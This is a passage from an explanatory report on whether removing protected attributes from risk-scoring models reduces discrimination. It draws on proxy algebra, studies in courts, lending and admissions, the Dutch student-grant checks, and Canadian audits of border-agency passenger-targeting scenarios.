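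The new gap is βΔx plus γ times the difference between the average guess for members and the average guess for everyone else. By the standard least-squares formula, each unit of x changes the guess by Cov(x, s) / Var(x), the covariance of x and s divided by the variance of x. The average guesses therefore differ by Δx times that amount. Because s takes only two values, Δx equals Cov(x, s) / Var(s). The difference is then Cov(x, s)² / (Var(x) Var(s)), which is R², the share of the variance in s that x explains. So:

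gap without s = βΔx + γR²

With several features, βΔx becomes the sum of their contributions, and R² comes from predicting s with all of them at once. If the features contain no linear information about the group, R² is 0 and γ disappears. If they identify the group perfectly, R² is 1 and removing s changes nothing. In the earlier example, the route alone has an R² of 0.29, so a model using only the route would retain 29% of γ.

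*On the Direction of Discrimination* (2018) describes proxies as arising under the same two conditions, when an attribute is useful for prediction and other data allow an approximate guess at it. In the formula, this means γ and R² must both be nonzero.

#### Two cases with opposite results

In the first case βΔx is 2, γ is 10 and R² is 0.49. With the attribute included, members of group A score 12 points higher on average. Without it, the gap is 2 + 4.9 = 6.9 points. Removing the attribute narrows the gap considerably, but almost half of the penalty for membership remains as extra weight on permitted data.

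In the second case βΔx is 10, γ is −10 and R² is 0.3. Here x might be the number of times officers have inspected a passenger before. If officers used to stop members of group A more often for no good reason, x makes them look riskier than they are. Suppose the developers fit the model to reliable results from random searches, which show that both groups offend at the same rate. The model then subtracts 10 points from members of group A to correct for the inflated feature, and the gap is 0. If a ban meant to protect group A removes s, the model keeps only 3 points of that correction and the gap rises to 7.

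The difference between the two formulas is γ(1 − R²). Removing the attribute lowers group A's score relative to others when γ is positive and raises it when γ is negative. An official who knows only that the software does not receive the attribute cannot tell which has happened.

#### When does removal "amplify" discrimination?

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, describes an imaginary society where monthly pay is 1,000 plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A data scientist fits a model to ten people's salaries, leaving out ethnicity, and gets 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The model's figure for each year of education is too high because immigrants in the example have less education, so low education partly stands in for being an immigrant.

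Žliobaitė concludes that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, but whether it does depends on what the blind model is compared with. Natives in the example earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and a model that includes ethnicity reproduces that gap. The blind model reduces it to 333. Education alone accounts for only 260 of this, and the other 73 comes from prejudice, which inflates the model's weight on education. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls this kind of remainder latent discrimination. The blind model thus produces a much smaller gap than a model that uses ethnicity, but a larger one than a model that weights education at its true rate.

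To obtain that third model, Žliobaitė proposes fitting the score with the sensitive attribute and then replacing the attribute's term with the same constant for everyone. This leaves a gap of βΔx. The gap would be 2 in the first case above, better than the blind model's 6.9, but 10 in the second, worse than the blind model's 7, because the procedure discards the whole correction. Developers also can't fit the model if a ban prevents them from holding the sensitive data.

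#### Assumptions, and what changes with a threshold

The algebra assumes a linear score, fitted by least squares, in which each feature has the same weight for both groups. It also assumes that developers fit both versions to the same passengers they use to measure the gap. The gap may differ in a new population. A more flexible model can use combinations of features that a linear guess misses, so more of the attribute's influence may remain than R² indicates.

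The formulas also describe average scores, but an agency acts only on scores above a threshold. Suppose scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the threshold selects 0.5% of passengers outside group A. If group A's average score is 12 points higher, 8.4% of its members are selected, 17 times the rate for others. If the gap is 6.9 points, 3% are selected, six times the rate for others. Reducing the gap by less than half cuts the ratio by almost two thirds, but even a modest difference in averages still produces very unequal selection.

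Höltgen and Oliver examine this problem for logistic regression, a common model that turns a weighted sum into a probability. A coefficient for group membership shifts the sum by a fixed amount, but the effect on the probability depends on the person's starting probability. In their example, a shift that raises a probability from 90% to 95% also raises one from 50% to 68%. If the threshold is 50%, many people will fall on different sides of it solely because of their group. Predicted probabilities in passenger screening are usually far lower because offenders are rare. At such low probabilities, the same shift roughly doubles the predicted risk, for instance from 0.1% to 0.2%, which could easily move someone across a low threshold.

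Experiments on other kinds of data have found effects ranging from almost none (*A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, 2020) to a reduction in the gap of up to about 80% (Höltgen and Oliver).

### Biased enforcement records

Removing a sensitive attribute cannot correct the recorded outcomes a model learns from. A linear model that includes the attribute exactly reproduces the average difference between the groups in its training records, whether or not that difference is real. A model without the attribute still reproduces whatever part of the difference its other inputs can predict.

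Suppose that, as in the earlier example of biased seizure records, 1% of people in both groups carry contraband, but officers searched a random 10% of group A and only 1% of everyone else. If the database treats everyone they did not search as innocent, a model that includes the group will rate its members as ten times as risky as everyone else. The database will show contraband for 0.061% of passengers on the route and 0.014% of those elsewhere, so a model that has only the route will rate it as more than four times as risky, even though the true risk is 1% everywhere.

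Testing the models on more records of the same kind would not reveal the error, because both would appear to predict seizures well. If the agency then sends more officers to meet passengers from the route, the next records will contain even more seizures there.

An outcome is often known only if someone made a particular decision. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid a loan, and a border agency does not learn what was in a suitcase that nobody opened. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) suggests learning decision rules that include some randomness, so that the agency keeps collecting outcomes for people it would otherwise ignore.

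Staff at Sydney airport, who look for food, plants and other material that could bring in pests or disease, normally recorded a passenger's details only when they found something undeclared. To get complete records for *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017), they carried out a census of one arriving flight between June and August 2015, recording every passenger's age, citizenship group, occupation and declaration. The census avoided the bias from choosing whom to search, but passengers on one flight may not resemble those on others.

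Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how biased records and proxies interact. They trained blind models on standard datasets after falsifying some of the outcomes for a disadvantaged group, then tested the models on unaltered data. In one census dataset, they relabelled 20% of high-earning women as low earners. Before the change, the share of high earners the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points higher among men than among women. The gap grew to 21 points after the change, and to 55 when they relabelled all high-earning women. The models never received anyone's sex, but the other data predicted it very well.

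In an employment dataset where the other data predicted ethnicity only weakly, even falsifying every favourable outcome for the disadvantaged group raised the difference between groups only from 5 points to 9. The false records still did harm, because the model could not link them to one group and so made more mistakes about both. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the false records also had less effect on the gap when Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time from the same dataset.

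Proxies can cause problems even when every record is correct. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows mathematically that if a dataset lacks a relevant factor correlated with a group, features associated with the group can stand in for that factor. At an airport, the missing factor might be whether a passenger is bringing food to relatives. A route popular with visiting families would then raise the score of everyone on it, including passengers carrying no food. The paper notes that this problem is often indistinguishable from biased records in practice.

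### Finding proxies and deleting them

Developers usually look for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute s from the permitted data x. Ceccon and colleagues measure its success as the probability that it gives a randomly chosen member of one group a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the data predict group membership no better than chance, and 1 means that they separate the groups perfectly. Across their datasets, the values ranged from 0.68 for ethnicity in the employment data to 0.998 for sex in a collection of chest X-rays.

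A high value shows that the data could reveal the group, but not that the screening model uses that information. A surname may predict ethnicity well and still have no weight in the risk score. *On the Direction of Discrimination* therefore combines the model that predicts the outcome with the model that predicts the group to flag the features that act as proxies in that score. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, measures how much each feature contributed to each person's score and tests whether those contributions reveal the person's group. If the score does not use surnames, their contribution is zero for everyone and they cannot affect the test. Both methods require knowing the protected attribute for at least a sample of people.

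Developers can delete a proxy once they find it, but others may take its place. If they delete the route, a model may rely more on the departure airport, the airline or the travel agency. *Classification* gives the example of a firm that predicts income from people's DNA. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry, because ancestry has left traces throughout the genome.

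Charpentier raises a different objection, that deleting any variable may also remove information relevant to the prediction. Suppose that 1% of passengers on the route carry contraband and 0.1% of passengers elsewhere do, regardless of group. The rule that selects late bookers on the route sends 2,100 people to be searched, and officers can expect to find contraband on 21 of them. If the agency deletes the route and picks 2,100 late bookers at random, officers can expect to find contraband on about four. But they will search only about 210 innocent members of group A instead of nearly 1,190.

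If 1% of passengers carried contraband on every route, and this route had looked risky only because officers used to search group A more often, officers would find 21 offenders whether or not the system used the route, so the agency would lose nothing by deleting it. The agency cannot tell from its old seizure records whether passengers on the route carry contraband more often, but it could find out by searching randomly chosen passengers on and off the route.

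## What happened in other fields when protected attributes were removed from predictions?

Researchers have compared predictions made with and without protected attributes in courts, lending and college admissions, where they often know both the attribute and the outcome. Removing the attribute narrowed the gap between groups in some of these studies, hardly changed it in others and sometimes widened it. No border agency or researcher appears to have published the same comparison for a real passenger-targeting system. Such a test would need booking data, each passenger's ethnicity or religion, and reliable results for passengers whom officers did not search.

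### Defendants and mortgage borrowers

American judges use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the commonly used scores leave out race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, examined the effect of leaving it out in 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had released a black or white man before trial. They predicted whether each man would miss a court date, using inputs that included his age, charges, criminal record, previously missed court dates and the average income in the county where police arrested him.

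In these cases, 16% of black defendants and 10% of white defendants missed at least one court date. When the model included race, it predicted a risk 3.5 percentage points higher for a black defendant than for a white defendant with otherwise identical data. Differences in the other data accounted for the remaining 2.5 points of the 6-point average gap.

When Yang and Dobbie removed race from their predictions, the weights on other factors changed and reproduced part of its effect. A drink-driving charge lowered a defendant's predicted risk by 6.4 points with race included and by 7.2 without it. White defendants faced such charges three times as often, so the larger weight favoured them. Being ten years older lowered the risk by 2.6 points with race included and by 2.8 without it, which also favoured white defendants because they were about three years older on average.

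Yang and Dobbie conclude that leaving out race does not eliminate its influence, because every input they tested was correlated with it. But the influence that returned through those inputs looks small, apparently because they were too weakly correlated with race to reconstruct it. The changes in these two weights widen the average gap by only about 0.12 points, whereas the race term had contributed 3.5. Other inputs may have added more, but the blind model's gap is probably much closer to 2.5 points than to 6.

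The blind model narrows the gap but is less accurate, underestimating how often black defendants miss court and overestimating how often white defendants do. Someone who thinks a court should never hold a group's average record against an individual will accept this loss of accuracy, but a court that cares only about attendance may not.

Yang and Dobbie set a stricter standard for the blind model, that race should not influence any of its weights. They propose two ways to meet it. Developers can estimate the weights with race in the model and then score everyone as if they had the same race, much as Žliobaitė proposes for salaries. Or they can estimate the weights from white defendants alone and apply them to everybody. Yang and Dobbie report that either method would substantially reduce the number of black defendants detained, compared with commonly used scores. The small shifts in the two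 weights above could still have a large effect, because only scores above a threshold lead to detention and many defendants may be close to it.

Missing outcomes are a smaller problem in the court data than in border data. Judges released about 85% of defendants, and the courts recorded whether each released defendant, black or white, attended court.

Removing race seems to have made less difference to mortgage prices. In *The Input Fallacy*, the legal scholar Talia Gillis used data on Boston mortgage applicants to simulate a lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk of default. Leaving out race barely changed the price gap between white and minority borrowers, because the rest of the application contained much of the same information. Gillis argues that regulators can't prevent discrimination by controlling a model's inputs and should test the prices it produces instead.

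The results differ from New York's partly because the data differ. A dozen facts about a criminal case contain less information from which to infer race than a full credit application does, and passenger data could resemble either.

### When the attribute works in the group's favour

In both of those cases, any use of race would have counted against the minority. The lending study by Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) describes the opposite situation. They used a large set of loan records from an international online lender to simulate three legal regimes. The first bars the lender from collecting or using a borrower's gender, the second lets it collect gender but not use it to predict repayment, and the third allows both.

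Women in these data repaid more reliably than men with similar applications, and a model that included gender could account for this difference. A model without gender treated women more like men. Banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. Here γ, the weight on group membership in the earlier formula, is negative.

The lender could still reduce some of the harm if it was allowed to collect gender without using it in the prediction. For example, it could rebalance the model's training records to include as many women as men, or consider women's results when choosing the model's settings. Both methods require knowing which applicants are women. A ban on holding sensitive data, such as the one in the EU's PNR Directive, would therefore rule out remedies that a ban on using the data in predictions would allow.

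#### College admissions

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns college admissions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe it in detail in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*; three of them first published it in 2018 with the economist Ashesh Rambachan. The data come from a national survey of Americans who entered eighth grade in 1988. The researchers used the school records of 4,274 white and 469 black students who had attended a four-year college to predict who would finish with a grade average below 2.75 (roughly "mostly B's"). They then simulated a college that admits half of the students.

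Researchers compared three models for admitting students. One did not receive race. Another used school grades and test scores adjusted so that black and white students had the same average on each. The last used race as an input. To hold academic results constant, the researchers required that 14% of admitted students end up with a GPA below 2.75. Black students, who were about 10% of the sample, then made up 7% of the class with the model that did not receive race, 11% with the adjusted data and 19% with the model that used race.

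The model that used race did better because school records predicted college results differently for black and white students. The model without race had to apply one relationship to everyone, so it ranked some students badly. It placed some black students in the second-riskiest tenth of applicants, while the model that used race accurately placed them in the safest tenth.

These results depend on what the college does with the predictions, although they are often cited as proof that ignoring race harms minorities. Each share is a point on a curve that trades diversity against academic standard. The college moves along the curve by ranking black and white applicants separately and deciding how far down each list to go. If it admits half of the sample, about 2,370 students, a 19% black share would mean admitting roughly 450 of the 469 black students. The experiment therefore measures how much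 diversity a college could achieve at a given academic standard if it wanted more. A college that added race to its formula and admitted the top half would not necessarily get the same result, and neither would a border agency that added ethnicity to a risk score.

Many American colleges also gave some applicants an explicit preference based on race until the Supreme Court banned the practice in 2023. Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, modelled admissions decisions from 2012 to 2020 to estimate the effect of removing race, and found that it depended on how selective the college was. No agency is known to lower a passenger's risk score to help a disadvantaged group, so a ban on sensitive data in passenger screening would not remove a deliberate preference as it did in admissions.

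#### Data that mean different things for different groups

Kleinberg and colleagues explain the mechanism with an imaginary firm that wants to predict which salespeople will sell the most, using their past sales and their managers' ratings. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest possible rating. A model without data on gender will use the ratings, because they are informative for half the staff, and will therefore underestimate how much the women will sell. Adding gender lets the model learn to ignore the ratings for women while still using them for men.

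The previous section's algebra could not represent this case because it gave each input the same weight for both groups. Here, what one input means depends on the protected attribute. Something similar could happen with one-way tickets, which are unusual for most holidaymakers but may be routine for migrant workers who do not know when a job will end. If workers from one country often travel this way, a blind score that treats one-way tickets as suspicious will flag many of these workers for ordinary behaviour. A score that included their background could give the ticket less weight.

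A model needs accurate outcome data to learn that the same record can mean different things for different groups. In another example, Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a city whose police make many false arrests of black residents. A model that uses race to predict missed court dates can learn that an arrest is weaker evidence of risk for a black defendant, but only because the researchers assume that the court records attendance correctly for everyone. If the model had to predict further arrests by the same police, access to race would let it reproduce the police's bias more exactly.

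### Removing related data as well

One response to proxies is to delete them along with the protected attribute. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues tested this in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (2023), using American census records, a standard dataset for predicting who earns at least $50,000. In one version they removed gender and marital status and kept 13 other inputs. In a stricter version they also removed age, race and every input noticeably correlated with any of the four. This left years of education, occupation, type of employment, working hours, and capital gains and losses.

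The stricter version did not hide gender. A second model could still predict it with a score of 0.80, down from 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how the models' performance changed. The gap is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identified.

| Model | Gap, gender and marital status removed | Gap, related data also removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
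|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.5 points | 7.0 points | 81.0% | 73.7% |
| Decision tree | 7.6 points | 4.9 points | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Support vector machine | 6.4 points | 3.5 points | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| LightGBM | 3.8 points | 4.7 points | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| XGBoost | 6.4 points | 4.0 points | 87.0% | 83.8% |
| Random forest | 2.2 points | 7.0 points | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 5.3 points | 1.7 points | 84.9% | 81.6% |

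The gap shrank for four of these models and grew for three, and every model became less accurate. Logistic regression's accuracy fell below 75%, which a program could reach by labelling everyone a low earner.

Some of the changes in the gap could easily be chance. The test data contained only about 165 high-earning women, so a different decision about five of them moves the gap by three points, and Cornacchia and colleagues split the data into training and test records only once. The experiment also had no version in which the models received gender, so it measures what deleting related data adds to a ban, but not the effect of the ban itself.

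They also tried three methods designed to reduce bias, which use gender to check and correct the model during training but not when it makes a prediction. The gap shrank for all three after the related data were removed, in one case from 24.5 points to 5.3. But before the removal, two had performed much worse than any of the ordinary models, so they had more room to improve.

A second test in the same study gave a different result. For each person a model labelled a low earner, Cornacchia and colleagues generated up to 100 altered profiles that would change the decision, then used the gender-predicting model to check whether these profiles looked like those of the opposite sex. If women's profiles have to look more like men's to succeed, but not the reverse, the model probably favours characteristics associated with men. For the neural network, the difference between women and men on this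 measure rose from 71 to 92 percentage points when the related data were removed, even though its gap in correctly identified high earners fell to the lowest in the table. An agency could therefore present the same change as a success or a failure, depending on which measure it reported.

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, offer an alternative to deletion. They apply it to the models governments use to decide which unemployed workers should get extra help finding a job. Many useful inputs in these models, like postcodes, are contentious because they correlate with race or other prohibited characteristics. Pope and Sydnor keep these inputs and, like Yang and Dobbie, score everyone as if they had the same prohibited characteristics. According to Pope and Sydnor, this removes the proxy effects and preserves more accuracy than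 barring the contentious inputs altogether.

The method removes only the extra weight an input gains by standing in for a protected attribute. At a border, a route would keep the weight supported by its own seizure record, and that weight would still affect the people who fly it. If the record is biased, the method leaves that bias in place too.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

The closest government case to passenger screening comes from the Netherlands. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents, and it sends inspectors to check on students it suspects of claiming the higher grant while living at home. From 2012 it chose whom to investigate partly with a risk profile based on three factors. Students received higher scores if they were in vocational education, were younger, or had an address near their parents'. The profile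 did not use nationality, ethnicity or migration background.

Each criterion is somewhat related to the kind of fraud DUO was looking for. For example, a student registered at an uncle's house three streets from home can easily keep living with their parents. But Dutch students with a migration background are more likely to be in vocational education, and many live close to their families in the large cities. The criteria therefore made them more likely to be flagged, even though the profile did not include their background.

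In June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students whom lawyers had represented in disputes over these checks had a migration background. The education minister stopped use of the profile and ordered an investigation. The journalists' finding was strong reason for suspicion, but students who hire a lawyer may differ from the other students DUO checked. Measuring the disparity required comparing everyone DUO selected with everyone who received the grant.

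Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines government algorithms, did this with data on more than 250,000 students. DUO had no record of their migration background, so the national statistics office supplied it as totals for groups of students. Students with a non-European migration background had received high risk scores more often than students of Dutch origin, and DUO had also selected them for checks more often.

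Human decisions, as well as the profile, could have contributed to the disparity. After the software assigned the scores, DUO employees chose which students to investigate further, and inspectors then visited their homes. Each step could increase or reduce an imbalance, as officers' reviews can in passenger screening.

In March 2024 the minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, apologised on behalf of the government and acknowledged that the checks had indirectly discriminated. In November 2024 his successor, Eppo Bruins, announced that the state would compensate more than 10,000 students, at a cost of about €61 million. Students who had lost their grant or been fined because of the checks did not have to prove that the profile had treated them unfairly.

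DUO never used migration background in the profile, so we can't tell from this case whether using it would have made outcomes more or less equal. But the case does show that a government can leave a protected attribute out of a simple rule for more than a decade and still select people unequally. Checking the list of inputs for forbidden data would not have revealed the inequality.

### Which of these conditions hold in passenger screening?

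The table applies the findings to passenger screening.

| Condition | Effect of removing the attribute | Passenger screening |
|---|---|---|
| The model had used the attribute to raise the group's risk | Gap narrows | Likely if the model learns from biased enforcement records |
| The other data reveal the attribute almost completely | Little change | Possible for detailed bookings, less so for sparse ones |
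| The model had used the attribute to correct misleading data | Gap widens | Possible only with reliable outcomes for every group |
| People wrote the rule by hand | Depends on how they rewrite it | Common |

#### Enforcement records

If seizure records are biased because officers searched one group too often, removing the attribute should narrow the gap, as it did in New York. Other data will still reflect part of the bias.

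Biased records also weaken the case for letting a model use the protected attribute to correct other data. That argument works in the lending and admissions studies because loan repayment is a clear outcome and colleges record grades for all their students. A border agency would need to search people from every group at random to get outcome data of similar quality.

If a group's records are unreliable, developers could also remove its members from the training data. Ceccon and colleagues tried this after falsifying a fifth of the favourable outcomes for the disadvantaged group. In six of eight tests, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it, but in only one of those was the improvement larger than its standard deviation across repeated runs. This method is also poorly suited to border data. When officers search one group heavily and ignore others, much of the error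 is in the records of the ignored groups, whose offenders look innocent because nobody searched them. Removing the heavily searched group would leave the model with the least complete records.

#### Rare offences

The outcomes predicted in these studies were common. About 15% of the New York defendants missed a court date, which gave Yang and Dobbie roughly 40,000 cases from which to estimate the weights. An agency looking for terrorists may have a handful of past cases, and one looking for drugs may have only a few hundred on a given route. With so few cases, it cannot reliably tell whether a one-way ticket means something different for one group than for another. Giving the model the protected attribute would then be more likely to add noise than to correct errors.

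The rarity of offenders also changes which measure matters. The census study compared how many of the male and female high earners the model correctly identified. At a border, the equivalent is the share of each group's smugglers that the system catches. In the earlier example of a million passengers, that share was similar in both groups, so comparing it would have missed the sixfold difference in false positive rates. None of these experiments directly measured how a ban affects the false positive rate when one person in a thousand, or in a hundred thousand, is an offender.

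#### Rules written by hand

Most of the experiments above involve refitted models, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an analyst deletes a condition from a handwritten rule.

Suppose that, in the earlier example with 100,000 passengers, a rule selects late bookers on the route who belong to group A. It selects 1,200 people, or 12% of the group. A new law then forbids the use of group membership, and the analyst deletes that condition. The rule now selects every late booker on the route, which adds 900 passengers from outside group A. An auditor would find that group A's share of the people selected had fallen from 100% to 57%, even though the same 1,200 members were still selected.

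The result changes if officers have time to search only 1,200 people. If they pick those 1,200 at random from the 2,100 matches, they will search about 690 members of group A, so the deletion will spare roughly 510 others in the group. In this example, group A benefits only if the agency cannot search everyone the rule selects.

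## What did Canada's auditors find in air passenger targeting?

The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) selects air passengers partly with rules written by people, and three official inquiries have examined those rules. The privacy commissioner audited the national-security rules in 2017. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) later read every rule in force on one day in 2021. The CBSA's own 2022 evaluation compared how often the agency selected different groups of travellers.

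All three inquiries examined a narrow ban. The CBSA removes only data about health and sex life, and its analysts may use nationality, age and sex. The Canadian evidence can therefore show which data a narrow ban leaves in use and how much an agency knows about the results, but not what happens when a government bans the data most closely related to ethnicity.

### Scenarios and flight lists

The CBSA selects passengers either automatically, using scenarios, or manually, through Flight List Targeting. In the manual method, officers pick people from the passenger lists of flights that seem risky. They draw on past cases and intelligence but follow no written criteria.

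Both methods can lead to a target, and so to a secondary examination. The CBSA uses the results of these examinations to revise which characteristics it treats as signs of risk. NSIRA describes this as a feedback loop. Any bias in past examinations can therefore carry over into new selections.

Auditors can read a scenario, but they may find no record of why an officer picked a passenger from a flight list. Canadian regulations allow PNR data to be used only to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious transnational crime. NSIRA checked 59 targets that began with a manual choice and could tell in only 29 that the officer had suspected such an offence. Officers had cleared most of the passengers they picked without issuing a target, so their reasons for those choices were even harder to recover. NSIRA's conclusions about discrimination therefore rest mainly on the scenarios.

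### What NSIRA examined

NSIRA studied the programme as it operated between November 2020 and September 2021. It read the templates for all scenarios active on 26 May 2021, and the supporting documents and results for 12 of them. It also watched a live demonstration of the system and examined 83 targets issued between January and March 2021, 59 from flight lists and 24 from scenarios.

The CBSA chose three of the 12 scenarios, and NSIRA chose the rest to get a varied selection. Because the sample was not random, the proportion with problems may differ from the proportion among all scenarios. The pandemic had also disrupted normal travel, which makes some of the results less typical.

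The government removed much from the published version, including the number of active scenarios, how many of them used each protected attribute, and nearly all the detailed examples. Readers can follow NSIRA's reasoning but can't check how common most of the problems were.

### Nationality, age and sex in the rules

NSIRA found that scenarios often included protected attributes. Analysts could use citizenship, sex and date of birth directly. Other conditions were closely related to national origin, such as the country that issued the passport, the cities on the itinerary, phone numbers, addresses and travel agency codes. A phone number has a country prefix, for example, and an agency code shows where a passenger booked. NSIRA notes that travel from a country indicates citizenship more reliably when few tourists go there or restrictions keep other travellers out.

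The CBSA had tried to stop scenarios from relying mainly on such data, apparently by adding "behavioural" indicators, but this did not always work. NSIRA found that some of these indicators were closely related to national origin. Others were too broad to exclude many people, such as travelling on a passport, which most international air passengers do. For example, a rule might select men of a certain nationality who board in that country's capital and carry a passport. Although this rule has four conditions, in practice it selects male citizens flying from home.

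#### One profile across many scenarios

The national security scenarios concentrated on one passenger profile. Each scenario looked specific when read alone because it combined that profile with different details. The published review does not describe the profile, but it reports elsewhere that the scenarios together gave disproportionate attention to certain nationalities and sexes.

For example, suppose 20 scenarios all select only men of the same nationality, and each adds a different travel pattern that fits 1% of those men. If the patterns are independent, the 20 scenarios together select 18% of those men and nobody else. An official who approved the scenarios one at a time could find each of them reasonable.

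The CBSA reviewed its scenarios individually. Since 2016 it had also studied the combined effect of its national-security scenarios, though not on a fixed schedule, and its analysis agreed with NSIRA's. NSIRA seems to have based its finding of concentration on the share of scenarios that used the profile. The share of selected passengers who fitted the profile could be larger or smaller, because some scenarios match far more people than others.

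NSIRA did not examine whether the scenarios disproportionately affected particular racial or religious groups. It recognised that citizenship can be closely related to race and religion, but said that passenger data alone could not establish the connection. The review therefore provides no direct evidence about the groups that European bans on sensitive data are mainly meant to protect.

#### Changes in wording, and a proxy for health

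One scenario included a note about changing its description to name a country, to show the privacy commissioner that the agency was not using ethnicity. The scenario's conditions stayed the same. NSIRA took the note as a sign that staff did not understand what they had to change to reduce the risk of discrimination. This single example illustrates why an auditor needs to read a rule's conditions as well as its description.

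The ban on health data did not prevent the CBSA from selecting travellers by their risk of infection. Between January and June 2021, the agency used PNR data to select travellers who had passed through countries with high rates of COVID-19. It did not need their medical information because their itineraries served as a rough substitute. NSIRA accepted that customs law authorised the practice, but pointed out that it did not comply with the regulations limiting the use of PNR data to terrorism and serious transnational crime. Selecting people by their risk of infection may well be justified in a pandemic.

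### The evidence behind the rules

A scenario that disadvantages travellers on a protected ground needs a bona fide justification, so NSIRA checked whether the documents supporting each scenario contained recent and reliable reasons for its conditions. It assessed each scenario's documents as a whole and found an adequate justification for only one of the 12 scenarios.

| What the documents contained | Scenarios, out of 12 |
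|---|---|
| Objective and credible information | 9 |
| A clear connection to the offence | 9 |
| Information no more than five years old | 8 |
| A past case in which officers confirmed an offence | 7 or 8 |
| A reason for every indicator | 1 |
| Enough detail to judge whether the sample was representative | 1 |

For nine of the scenarios, the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) could not find at least one of the documents it had cited, and one scenario relied on speculation in a newspaper opinion piece. Some indicators had no stated reason, so the agency could not show why it was using them. Several of these were closely related to protected attributes. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) gives two slightly different counts for confirmed offences.

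A poorly documented scenario may still have a good basis, since the analyst may have had sound intelligence and failed to file it. NSIRA also looked at results from the airport, which provide a separate check.

The share of targets that led to a "resultant" examination, the agency's broad measure of success, ranged from 4.8% to 72.7% across scenarios. NSIRA does not publish the number of examinations behind these figures, and the extremes could come from very few cases, since one result from 21 examinations would give 4.8% and eight from 11 would give 72.7%. Three of the 12 scenarios produced no results in two years, because no passengers matched them or officers issued no targets. Many of the others uncovered offences other than the ones they were meant to find, which suggests their indicators were not very precise.

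The well-documented scenario also had the highest share of matched passengers who turned out to be of interest, at 16%, compared with under 5% for many of the others. This suggests that analysts can meet NSIRA's standard without making a rule less effective, but one scenario is not enough to show that better documentation leads to better targeting.

Without results from random examinations, these rates cannot show how much better than chance the scenarios were. A scenario that succeeds 10% of the time is useful if random examinations succeed 1% of the time, but not if they also succeed 10% of the time. Canada's Auditor General had recommended this comparison in 2007. The CBSA also didn't track offenders it caught by other means after failing to target them, so it could not estimate how many its targeting missed.

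A baseline matters for equality as well as efficiency. An agency that singles out a nationality needs to show that doing so helps it find offenders, which requires knowing how often it would find them otherwise.

#### A risk of discrimination

NSIRA concluded that the CBSA's practices created a risk of discrimination, but did not find that the agency had discriminated. The scenarios distinguished between travellers partly on protected grounds, and the consequences could be harmful. Officers collected personal information, sometimes passed it to foreign agencies, and held passengers for examinations lasting eight minutes to two and a half hours. Travellers who went through this repeatedly could lose confidence that the law treated them equally.

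Whether this was unlawful depended on the justification, which the CBSA had not consistently demonstrated. NSIRA said it would need data on the groups that travellers belonged to, and on how the process affected them, before it could reach a firm conclusion. The CBSA did not collect those data for each stage of targeting. It also did not check whether it had targeted the people who complained of discrimination at the border.

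### The 2017 privacy audit

An earlier audit by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017), covered only the national-security scenarios. The CBSA ran 188 of them in the year to 31 January 2017. They matched about 60,000 travellers, or 0.2% of the 29 million who arrived by air. Officers issued targets for 552 of these people, and the auditors read a sample of 90 files.

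Officers therefore cleared more than 99% of the travellers the software selected. This is much higher than the 85% cleared across all kinds of targeting in 2019–20, presumably because threats to national security are so rare. But officers had still scrutinized the people they cleared, and the CBSA had automatically sent the American border agency details of everyone who matched.

The CBSA reported that 50.9% of its national-security targets produced a result. The auditors considered this measure generous because it counted immigration problems, contraband and inconclusive outcomes such as another agency asking for information. If that rate applied to the 552 targets, about 280 of the 60,000 matched travellers, or roughly one in 210, led to a result of any kind.

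The audit was about privacy and did not compare groups, but parts of it are relevant to discrimination. The CBSA had promised in 2016 to review scenarios for their effects on human rights. The auditors found that it had launched some without a formal review, and they found no record of it changing or deleting any scenario on human rights grounds. The CBSA agreed to carry out and document the reviews, and said it had not identified any violations so far. By the time of NSIRA's review, the CBSA had a process for checking scenarios, but NSIRA could not tell whether the staff involved understood what counts as discrimination.

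The CBSA also told the commissioner that it kept no active record of people who matched a scenario but whom officers then cleared. These people are almost all of the software's false positives, so unequal treatment is very difficult to measure afterwards without records of them. An auditor who sees only the 552 targets cannot tell whether the 60,000 matches affected different nationalities equally.

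The audit also found that in about a third of the sample, border officers had recorded personal details in travellers' files with no obvious connection to national security, including medical information. One officer had described a traveller's struggle with post-traumatic stress disorder and listed the person's medication. Removing health data from airline records had not stopped officers from collecting it in person.

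### The agency's own evaluation

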